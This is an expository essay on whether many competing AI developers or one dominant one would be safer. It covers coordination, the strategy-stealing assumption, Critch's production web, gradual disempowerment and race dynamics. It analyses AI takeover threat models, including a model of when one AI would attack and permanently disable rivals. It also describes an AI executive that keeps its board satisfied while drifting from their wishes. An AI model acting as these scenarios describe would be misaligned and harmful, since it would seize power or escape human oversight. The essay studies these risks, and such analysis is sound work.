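Suppose people eventually invent something that lets a few users destroy the world. They will then need a reliable way to stop everyone from using it, which Christiano calls getting "our house in order". Alignment research looks useless in two cases. If they manage this before powerful AI arrives, nobody will build unsafe AI, so they won't need to have solved alignment in advance. If they never manage it, some later technology will destroy them even if their AI is aligned.

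This leaves out the case in which people learn to coordinate after powerful AI arrives but before the next great hazard. They can only do so if AI doesn't ruin them first, and aligned AI could also help them negotiate and enforce agreements. Christiano's roundup *My recent posts* describes the essay as explaining the benefit of solving alignment even if "we eventually need to build a singleton anyway" (a single body that can make decisions for the whole world).

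Christiano later gave a crude model of this in an exchange with Wei Dai. Let *P*₁ be the chance that people coordinate before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and *P*₂ the chance that they coordinate before a later hazard. Solving alignment raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 − *P*₁ if there is no later hazard, but by only *P*₂ − *P*₁ if there is one. If *P*₁ is 20% and *P*₂ is 70%, solving alignment raises the chance by 80 percentage points without the later hazard and by 50 with it.

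Christiano claimed that later hazards reduce the value of alignment by no more than about a factor of two. This is true if

(*P*₂ − *P*₁)/(1 − *P*₁) ≥ 1/2.

The factor of two assumes that people who failed to coordinate before powerful AI have at least an even chance of doing so before the next hazard. Wei Dai thought this was far too optimistic. As he read it, the essay had argued only that AI could help coordination as much as it helped people create destructive technology, which doesn't establish an even chance. If the chance is 10%, alignment keeps a tenth of its value instead of half. The even chance is a guess about politics, though alignment would still be worth a lot if the guess were somewhat too high.

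*Alignment is not all you need* warns that even if an alignment method is known, developers might rush to gain the advantage of moving first and never implement it properly. Wei Dai had a different worry, which applies even to developers who do everything right.

### Waiting for slow humans

Wei Dai thought that powerful AIs would face unanswered philosophical questions, some of them urgent. For example, an AI might need to decide whether to merge with another AI, or how to redesign itself without changing what it cares about. People are bad at settling such questions. He argued that their opinions tend to diverge when they have no experiments or proofs to check them, as happens in politics and religion.

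An aligned AI might have to wait while its owner works through difficult philosophical questions. An unaligned AI could go ahead, and would have no reason to join a pact that made everybody wait, since it would gain from its rivals' delay. Wei Dai saw this as an important difference from destructive technology, which almost every AI would want to prevent, whatever its goals.

Another participant doubted that unaligned AIs would face so little difficulty. Goals that emerged by accident from training might be as complicated as any person's, and the AI would also need to work out what they implied before it could safely redesign itself. Wei Dai's point is strongest for an AI with a simple, clear goal.

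If every AI served its owner, competition would still be a concern, though a lesser one. There would be no unaligned AIs to gain an advantage by acting without consulting people, but some owners would be more willing than others to let their AIs act without asking, and they would gain the same advantage. How serious the concern is depends on how much time consultation takes.

Christiano agreed that philosophical mistakes could be harmful, but he considered them a separate problem from alignment. He wanted an argument that some particular mistake would do great damage. Wei Dai thought it unlikely that anyone could predict all the urgent questions, so the lack of a clear example did not reassure him.

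### Bargaining with a coin flip

They discussed bargaining more than any other example. Two AIs with different goals might both gain by joining forces, but they would have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. Wei Dai worried that aligned AIs would be bad at this, because people still don't fully understand how rational parties should bargain.

Christiano thought simple methods would capture most of the gains. For example, if A and B have equal influence, they could build a powerful agent whose goal is to gain "meaningful control" over the future, and later flip a coin to decide which of them gets to use that control, so they would not need a theory of fair division.

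Wei Dai replied that the coin flip is much worse for some parties than for others. Suppose A and B can either have 50 units of resources each for certain, or flip a coin that gives the winner 99 and the loser 1. If A cares only about the average amount, it is indifferent, because the average is still 50. But suppose B's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so each doubling is worth the same to it. B then values the coin flip the same as about 10 guaranteed units, since √(99 × 1) is about 10.

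The coin flip also affects any other deal they might make. If failed talks lead to the coin flip, A can demand almost 90 of the 100 units, and B will still do better by accepting. An AI that had agreed in advance to settle disputes this way could therefore lose most of its owner's share without fighting anyone.

Christiano answered that B faces something like a coin flip anyway. A party that doesn't mind risk can keep making large bets until it either loses everything or becomes strong enough to win a war. Laws could forbid this, but a world that can enforce such laws could also stop dangerous coalitions from forming. Wei Dai offered a counterexample with three parties that each hold a third of the universe. Any one of them is safe alone, but A and B together can destroy C, so they have to bargain over C's share and neither has to gamble first.

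Wei Dai also thought that building a single approved merging method into an AI would be fragile, because rivals might find ways to exploit it. Christiano said he had never meant to do that and had offered the coin flip, one of many plausible methods, to show that the problem wasn't obviously hard. Aligned AIs could bargain badly, but Wei Dai did not show that they would bargain worse than unaligned AIs, which would face the same puzzles.

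### Can people copy an unaligned AI's strategy?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano explains why he expects aligned AI to be able to compete with unaligned AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it.

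The name comes from an argument about games. In noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible.

The researcher Jessica Taylor had used the same idea to argue that people with most of the world's resources could keep their share. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and each group could do whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so the people keep 99%. In the earlier example, this means both sides' resources grow at the same rate, so the defectors never catch up.

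Christiano did not think the assumption was always true, and he listed ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people may not know how to align AI, in which case they could not copy any strategy that relies on an advanced AI to do the planning. Another is that people are fragile. An unaligned AI might threaten to kill everyone, and people could not make the same threat in return if the AI could survive without air or food.

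People may also care less than an AI about the distant future and spend resources that the AI would save. Christiano expected this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the situation much. Wei Dai thought that was too glib, because even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's value. Christiano replied with another exception, that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

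Wei Dai's main objection was that an AI can't both defer to its owner and match the best strategist in the world, because an AI that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the owner's real interests with superhuman skill. He suspected Christiano of assuming that the AI carried out narrow requests, such as scheduling a meeting, when arguing that it was safe, but that it had the much broader task of gaining influence for its owner when arguing that it was competitive.

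Christiano said he meant what people would want after reflection, which includes staying in control and having useful resources even if they can't tell which resources those are. The narrow examples described intermediate steps in training. The final AI would learn from an even smarter AI that had all the information its unaligned rivals had about which resources were valuable. This answers the charge of inconsistency but makes the assumption depend heavily on an alignment method that nobody had built. Another reader needed a list of six senses of "short-term" and "long-term" preferences to work out what he meant.

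The assumption is also only about each group's share. If two groups with aligned AI fight a nuclear war, each may keep half of whatever is left, so the assumption could hold in a world that competition had ruined. Andrew Critch described several ways this might happen.

### The production web

Critch, an AI researcher, told the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post from 2021. In each of them, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person, company or machine is the cause. He called the main story the production web:

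1. Technology companies start selling software that can manage a business. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities trade mostly with one another. Robotic factories join them, and together they can run without anything from outside.
3. One of the companies develops software that can also do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of the companies' workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
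4. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown them what was going on.
5. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then, the factories are well defended and people depend on them.
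7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose influence. In a much faster version, there are a handful of automated trading organisations after 30 days. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and early in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories.

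All of the versions end the same way. Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to happen no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

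In the production web, the process is competition to produce more. A company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does, so fixing or closing a single company changes little. Critch concluded that making each AI care about human survival would be valuable and arguably necessary, but not enough. People would also have to reduce the pressure to produce or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He did not consider all such processes harmful. Competition between private regulators, for instance, might help society keep up with technology.

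### Were the companies' AIs aligned?

Several readers thought Critch had described ordinary misalignment. He wrote that the companies were loosely trying to maximise production, and that their real objectives were opaque networks of numbers left over from training. Christiano asked why a company would have such a goal if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate and trade with the others, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. If food and oxygen became scarce, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other AIs worked to secure electricity.

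He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't just explain to the board what was happening. Critch answered with a more detailed story. At first, the automated executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating this way, but the boards can't reach an agreement, and antitrust law may forbid one.

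Christiano did not accept that such an executive was aligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further and further from what they want was a standard example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. An AI isn't trying to do what its owners want if it acts well only when somebody can check and knows that its other actions will kill them.

Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He thought it was dangerous to round a number like 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This calculation applies to alignment only if small errors accumulate. If an AI notices that it has drifted from its owner's wishes and corrects itself, a million slightly imperfect decisions may do little harm. Critch doubted that alignment would correct itself in this way under most conditions.

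A commenter suggested that the people who disagreed were picturing the meetings differently. If a small team can keep an AI on course in a couple of days, then the AI starts out only slightly misaligned, and the real problem is the pressure to skip the meetings. If each meeting takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the alignment method was never very good. This seems right to me, and it makes the disagreement less about definitions than it first appears.

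Critch also agreed with a reader who suggested that his story needed both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either one. So the production web is weak evidence that competition would be catastrophic if every AI fully served its owner, but better evidence that competition can wear down alignment that is good but incomplete.

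### What does it cost to keep human values?

The strongest version of Critch's worry is that a company that reinvests everything will outgrow one that spends money on keeping people alive and happy. Over time, organisations that want resources only to acquire more might own nearly everything, even if few people wanted that.

Christiano thought this process was far too slow to matter. He gave the example of someone who saves 95% in a world where the average is 99%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share would have fallen by about half. Under a simple model, the loss is even smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner saves, and the economy grows by a factor *G*, someone who saves a fraction *s* keeps

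*G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1)

of their original share. The table gives the results for several savings rates.

| Savings rate | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 95% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Christiano is right if people can live well on a few percent of their income, which is plausible for the owners of a vast automated economy. They would also get richer even as their share fell. Someone who spends 50% of their income keeps only a hundredth of their share but has 100 times as much as before. The cost of survival may also be nearly fixed, so it would take a shrinking fraction of their income as they grew richer. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from savers to spenders, and that seizures in war would matter more than small differences in saving.

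The table is much less comforting for people who own very little. Someone who lives on wages saves hardly anything, and the wages may disappear once machines can do the work. An AI that serves its owner doesn't necessarily help people who own neither AI nor shares. To live well, they would then depend on the generosity of those who do, or on a government that taxes those owners.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. But he thought that in the early period, when many companies and states are growing quickly and nobody has secured a position, short-sighted, power-seeking organisations could overtake the others because their creators would fail to agree on limits. Christiano asked what the advantage was, if not the small difference in saving. Critch's best answer was that a company that never stops to consult its board can act sooner. He did not say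 how much faster it would grow, and his argument works only if the advantage is large.

### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman thought governments would stop the production web if their own AIs were aligned. In 2021 he put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. A few governments could therefore force companies everywhere to slow down, and they had regulated industries and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction.

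Honest AI advisers would tell those governments that the current course would kill everyone, including their own leaders. Shulman said the choice was more like avoiding nuclear war, which leaders have a strong selfish reason to do, than limiting climate change for the world's benefit. He expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the risk, but said this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

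One of Critch's other stories is harder to dismiss in this way. Two countries each build an automated system to detect attacks, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to trust the system. Both systems are trying to do what their owners want, so they are aligned in Christiano's sense.

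Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to systems too incompetent to foresee the danger. The reply was that leaders might overestimate an AI's military judgement because it was excellent at other things, and that competition would leave them little time to check. Shulman's objection is persuasive for AI that forecasts much better than people, but less so for the years before that, when an AI may be good enough to deploy but not to warn its owner reliably. Shulman himself thought that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though they probably wouldn't.

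### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) broadens this worry, arguing that people could permanently lose control of the future through small steps, without a sudden takeover. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

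AI could remove these needs one at a time. A government that gets nearly all of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Citizens may still vote, but they can no longer threaten to strike, and AI may write most of what they read about politics. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to protect it in another. For example, companies with more money can buy political influence, and governments that need voters less can give those companies what they want.

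This doesn't require companies that pursue production for its own sake, so it avoids one weakness of the production web. Most people can lose their bargaining power even if each AI follows its owner's instructions. It also explains why Christiano's savings calculation isn't fully reassuring. People keep their wealth only while governments protect their property, and those governments might come to depend on others instead.

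The main criticism resembles Shulman's answer to Critch. If people have aligned AI, it can warn them that they are losing power and help them organise while they still have votes, property and control of the government. Critics also doubt that the harm would reach everyone. The owners of the most powerful AI would presumably notice before they lost control of it, so a small ruling group might be a more natural result than the disempowerment of all humanity. That would still be terrible for most people, but it is a different danger that would require different measures to prevent.

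Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people's bargaining power would weaken, but a less convincing one that the loss would be irreversible. That depends on whether people act while they can see what is happening and can still change it, and people have a mixed record with slow problems.

### Where they disagree about the facts

Critch and his critics agreed that competition was dangerous while alignment was poor. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of an extinction this century caused by two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman could agree that the first kind of risk was substantial, because he thought competition was the main reason people would give badly aligned AI so much freedom. Critch's estimate does not show how much danger would remain if every AI served its owner.

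Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much an organisation gains when its AI stops consulting people. Christiano expected a well-aligned AI to understand its owner well enough to act quickly on its own, so the owner would lose almost nothing by insisting on loyalty. Critch expected that people would have to keep correcting AI, and that companies that skipped the corrections would pull ahead. Researchers could test this by letting similar AI systems run a business with and without regular human review, then comparing their profits and how far they departed from their owners' wishes.

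They also made different predictions about agreements. Shulman expected a few governments to hold most of the power for long enough to act on a clear warning. Critch thought people were on course to fail at this kind of bargaining unless researchers made real progress on it. He wanted newcomers to the field to work on bargaining instead of alignment. Shulman doubted that much of this technical work was needed, since aligned AI could do it later. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing the AI.

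## Would one dominant developer be safer than many?

A single dominant developer could take its time over alignment because no rival could overtake it. But nobody could stop it from abusing its power, or step in if it lost control of its AI. Researchers were comparing unipolar and multipolar scenarios before Christiano's 2016 post, partly because the two seemed to call for different preparations. If one AI was going to shape the future, nearly everything depended on its goals, whereas with many AIs people also had to worry about how they would compete. In January 2015, *Multipolar AI workshop with Robin Hanson* (Grace, 2015) announced a meeting to find promising research projects on futures with many similarly influential agents.

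### Bostrom's two worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined both scenarios in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). For the multipolar one, he imagined machine workers that were cheaper and more skilled than people in almost every job. People might keep some work where customers preferred a human, as buyers now pay more for some handmade goods. Otherwise, demand for human labor would fall, as demand for horses did after cars and tractors arrived.

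Wages would fall because software is cheap to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a job pays $20 an hour, a digital worker costs $2 an hour to run, and each doubling of the workforce lowers the wage by 20%. Firms gain by adding copies until the wage reaches $2, which takes a little over ten doublings. After the fourth doubling, the wage is already below $10, too little for a person who needs that much to live on. If firms doubled their copies every month, the fall to $2 would take less than a year.

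People who owned land or shares could still become very rich, but the digital workers would earn just enough to pay for their electricity and hardware. Bostrom worried that, at that level, competition would replace any worker that spent an hour on music or friendship with a copy that didn't. If software with no conscious experience could do the same work more cheaply, the economy might become immensely productive without any conscious beings to benefit from it.

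A single world power could prevent this by limiting copying or sharing out the income. But if it had the wrong goals, nobody would be strong enough to correct it. So Bostrom's analysis gives a reason to want a single power only if there is also a good way to choose its goals.

Christiano's savings calculation addresses part of this worry for owners, but not for people who live on wages. Governments could also agree to limit copying without merging into one power, though a country that limited it on its own would lose business to the others, as in Critch's production web scenario.

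### The speed of takeoff

Whether people expected one dominant developer or many depended largely on how fast they thought AI would improve. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of a fast takeoff, in which one project has a six-month lead over its rival. The project needs nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. It reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

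If every stage took ten times as long and the lead was still six months, the rival would reach the crossover point two years before the leader finished, so the lead would be much less likely to determine the outcome.

MIRI researchers tended to expect a fast takeoff, so they wanted aligned AI to arrive well ahead of any other. Its builders could then be careful and prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. Scott Alexander gave an argument for expecting a fast takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). By his count, evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but humans got from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. A small increase in intelligence might therefore make an enormous difference to what an AI can do. This evidence is fairly loose, because humans made the second step mostly by accumulating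 knowledge over many generations, without becoming much more intelligent.

Christiano thought a huge advantage for the first developer was conceivable but unlikely. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said he expected the first powerful systems to appear in a world that already had plenty of AI that was "almost as good", so the developers of those first systems could not make an enormous profit or be very choosy about how they used their AI. He also thought a human-level AI could not take over every computer on the internet, because much dumber AIs would already have taken over the easy ones.

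Christiano and MIRI disagreed about what counts as a solution to alignment partly because they had different forecasts of how close together developers would be. Christiano expected competition to be normal, so an alignment method had to add little enough expense and delay that developers could use it with rivals close behind. MIRI expected the leader to be further ahead, so a method could be slow and expensive as long as the leader had time to use it.

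### The case for many at OpenAI's founding

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit company that believed AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the original announcement as saying that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

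Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, gave their reasons in an interview that Alexander quotes. Altman argued that society keeps bad people in check because most people are good and can act together. He thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, but that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

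The founders also had a particular rival in mind, Google. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk wrote in 2016 that Google's AI company DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

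*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that wanting many people to have AI is different from wanting to beat Google to it, and that the second aim is a reason to race. In its view, a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was by itself, and publishing results would help create more competitors that might care less about safety.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander's essay appeared six days after the announcement. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines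 how soon the AI is run.

Alexander also thought OpenAI was worrying about the wrong thing. Its founders asked who would use a superintelligent AI, which assumes that somebody can control it. He thought that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, even a villain, the outcome would be far better than he had reason to expect.

He thought the fear that one company might use AI to dominate everyone was little reason for openness. If AI improves slowly, he argued, a government will notice and stop a company that is becoming, say, a quarter as powerful as itself. If AI can outgrow an army before the government reacts, takeoff is fast, and giving everyone the designs is reckless. But this argument assumes that the government would oppose a takeover. It doesn't cover a government that uses AI to seize power itself or willingly helps the company.

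The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) also disagreed. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed to how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. Dr. Amoral can't do much with a downloaded design if he doesn't have the computers to run it. This weakens Alexander's argument against publishing research but not his point about well-funded rivals. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community was still split over openness in August 2016, with many people afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

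OpenAI's leaders partly accepted Alexander's point. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, discussed the essay in an email to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business*, 2024). By June, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and distributing its *benefits* widely. That promise is safer, but it gives up much of the original argument, because people who receive only the benefits of someone else's AI, such as cheap medicine, can't use the AI to hold its owner in check.

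### Would rival AIs protect people?

The founders' argument concerns AI that people can use, but Wu's 2022 dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that many AIs would be better for humanity than one even if AIs were in charge. In the worst case, a single ruling AI could exterminate people at any time. If one of several competing AIs stood to gain from human extinction, its rivals might prevent the extinction just to keep that AI from getting stronger.

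Wu also doubted that one AI would become dominant. A breakthrough takes time to turn into power, and rivals can use that time to prepare a defence, which usually requires less than world domination. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world.

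Rivalry between AIs is weak protection, though. The AIs would protect people only as long as it suited them, and they might make a deal with one another at people's expense. They could also destroy the resources people need to survive without meaning to, as the companies do in the production web.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a better argument. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them are aligned, and humanity can form coalitions with them as small states do with larger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second outcome, but they warn that people might die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

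The argument assumes that alignment succeeds or fails separately for each AI, but developers of prosaic AGI would probably use similar methods. If there is a 10% chance that the shared method works for everyone and a 90% chance that it works for no one, a hundred AIs are no more likely than one to include an aligned AI. Unless developers try different approaches, having more of them doesn't make it more likely that one gets alignment right.

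### When would one AI defeat the rest?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how likely one winner is the "polarity problem". Their model has two AIs, both of which seek power. The first needs a time *A* to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second starts later by a lag *L* and then needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. The first wins if

*A* < *D* + *L*.

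The first AI therefore wins whenever the lag is longer than the attack, however good the defence. The table extends one of their examples, in which an attack takes about 30 days and a defence about 3, to other lags. All three times are uncertain, with standard deviations of 3 days for the attack and the lag and 1 day for the defence.

| Average lag | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.3% |
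| 24 days | 25% |
| 27 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 75% |
| 40 days | 99.9% |

The length of takeoff doesn't appear in the condition because it delays both AIs equally. Bostrom thought it mattered a lot. The views differ because this model assumes a finished defence works against any attacker, however capable. If a much stronger attacker could break through it, a fast takeoff would again favour the leader.

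An AI that could win might still not attack. If winning is worth 1 to it, peace 0.5 and a failed attack 0, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −4, the chance has to be above 90%. If a failed attack is no worse than peace, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker. They also recommend keeping AIs unsure whether they are ahead or behind, because an AI that might be behind has more reason to spend its time on defence.

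Extra rivals also discourage attacks. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, it would have only a 35% chance of beating all ten. Having more developers probably shortens the lag too. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that the world should have more AGI projects, because each additional project makes it harder to agree not to build such AIs and to catch a dangerous AI in time.

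The model is less informative about whether a world of many AIs would last. In the model, each AI makes one decision and a successful defence protects it for good, but real defences become outdated, so the leader could try again later. The AIs also can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is realistic when AIs can hide their strength and can't be trusted to keep a deal, but they accept that valuable trade might give the leader a reason to stay peaceful.

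### Who would control the dominant AI?

Alignment increases one danger of a unipolar world, which is that someone uses AI to seize power. Somebody who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. An AI that does what its operator wants would not refuse unless its developers had given it limits. If AI can do most of the work of an army and a government, a president or chief executive could carry out a coup with very few accomplices. Rival developers would make this harder, because the plotters' opponents would have comparable AI.

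OpenAI's founders saw this danger in their own company. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* reports that in September 2017, Sutskever objected to a proposed structure that he thought could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman and Sutskever remind Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They shared that fear, so they didn't want to let Musk become a dictator either.

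The danger extends to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential series of essays in 2024, wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider this fear reasonable, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

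A dominant developer could divide control internally, for example by requiring several people to approve any change to the AI's instructions and by letting outsiders inspect the instructions. These checks would help against one ambitious executive. They would be much less reliable against the developer's whole leadership, or against a government that can replace the inspectors.

### Would other states allow it?

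A country that is losing an AI race may try to stop the leader before it wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. If the threats worked, they would keep power divided among several states and slow the most dangerous projects.

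Rendall and colleagues doubt that countries would stop a rival's AI project. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since China and the United States lead in AI. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close.

But they think war would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. So the same evidence that makes a threat of sabotage believable could start the war the threat was meant to prevent. AI progress is also harder to measure than the size of a missile arsenal, so the two sides may disagree about who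 is ahead.

Researchers also disagree about how decisive a lead would be. Some fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, making its nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, a country that races for dominance may take all of these risks and still end up in a multipolar world.

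### Which risks rise and which fall?

| Danger | One dominant developer | Several comparable developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting safety to keep up | Lower once its lead is secure | Higher |
| One misaligned AI taking everything | Higher | Lower if their methods differ |
| A small group seizing power | Higher | Lower |
| War over AI | Lower once it is dominant, but higher on the way there | Higher if the balance keeps shifting |
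| Competition removing whatever doesn't pay | Lower if the developer wants to prevent it | Higher |

Even a secure lead would not remove all the pressure to hurry. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competition was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem, but guessed that without competition the problem might still be about a third as large. Most people want to be richer next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical.

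Getting to a unipolar world also looks more dangerous than being in one. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on alignment. In the race models, too, teams with large leads can be careful and still stay ahead. But Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to build such a lead encourages others to race, and that the lead helps only if whoever gains it wants to use it for safety. That can't be assumed, because a survey they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

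For the prosaic alignment problem, one dominant developer would be safer only if it already had a secure lead, cared about alignment and answered to somebody else. A joint international project might meet those conditions better than a company or a single country. Rendall and colleagues describe some proposals that resemble the American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and they expect similar obstacles. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if the other proposals failed. Such research would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it, whether or not that country came to dominate the others.

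## Have AI developers behaved as the argument predicts?

AI developers have mostly behaved as the argument predicts, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back in ways that a simple version of it would not predict. If the argument is right, developers who see a serious risk will still hold back less than they would like, because they expect to lose ground to rivals who don't hold back. They will also ask for rules that bind those rivals, since a rule that slows everyone removes most of the disadvantage of being slow.

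Both predictions are hard to test. Nobody can observe how careful a company's managers would be if they had no rivals, and managers have reasons to sound more careful than they are. A company that asks for regulation may fear what AI will do, or it may hope that the rules will keep smaller firms out. The most useful evidence comes from companies that gave something up while their rivals carried on, and from policies that state how a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

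### Do developers want to slow down?

Christiano told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that competition was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. He meant competition in a broader sense than an arms race between countries. He imagined a world in which everyone's property was perfectly secure, so that a cautious person could take some land and resources and develop AI as slowly as they liked. In the real world, he said, most resources are still unclaimed, and a country with better technology will claim more of them, even without a war. Cautious people therefore have to keep up with everyone else.

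He guesses that about a third of the problem would remain without competition. If impatience to get richer accounts for that third, some developers would be careless even without rivals, so carelessness alone doesn't show that competition caused it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI developers are trapped in a race they regret. Its proponents often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody defected. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says the dilemma explains almost nothing about AI because too many developers don't want to slow down at all. He says some don't believe in the risks, and others may be happy to accept a 10% chance of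 destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

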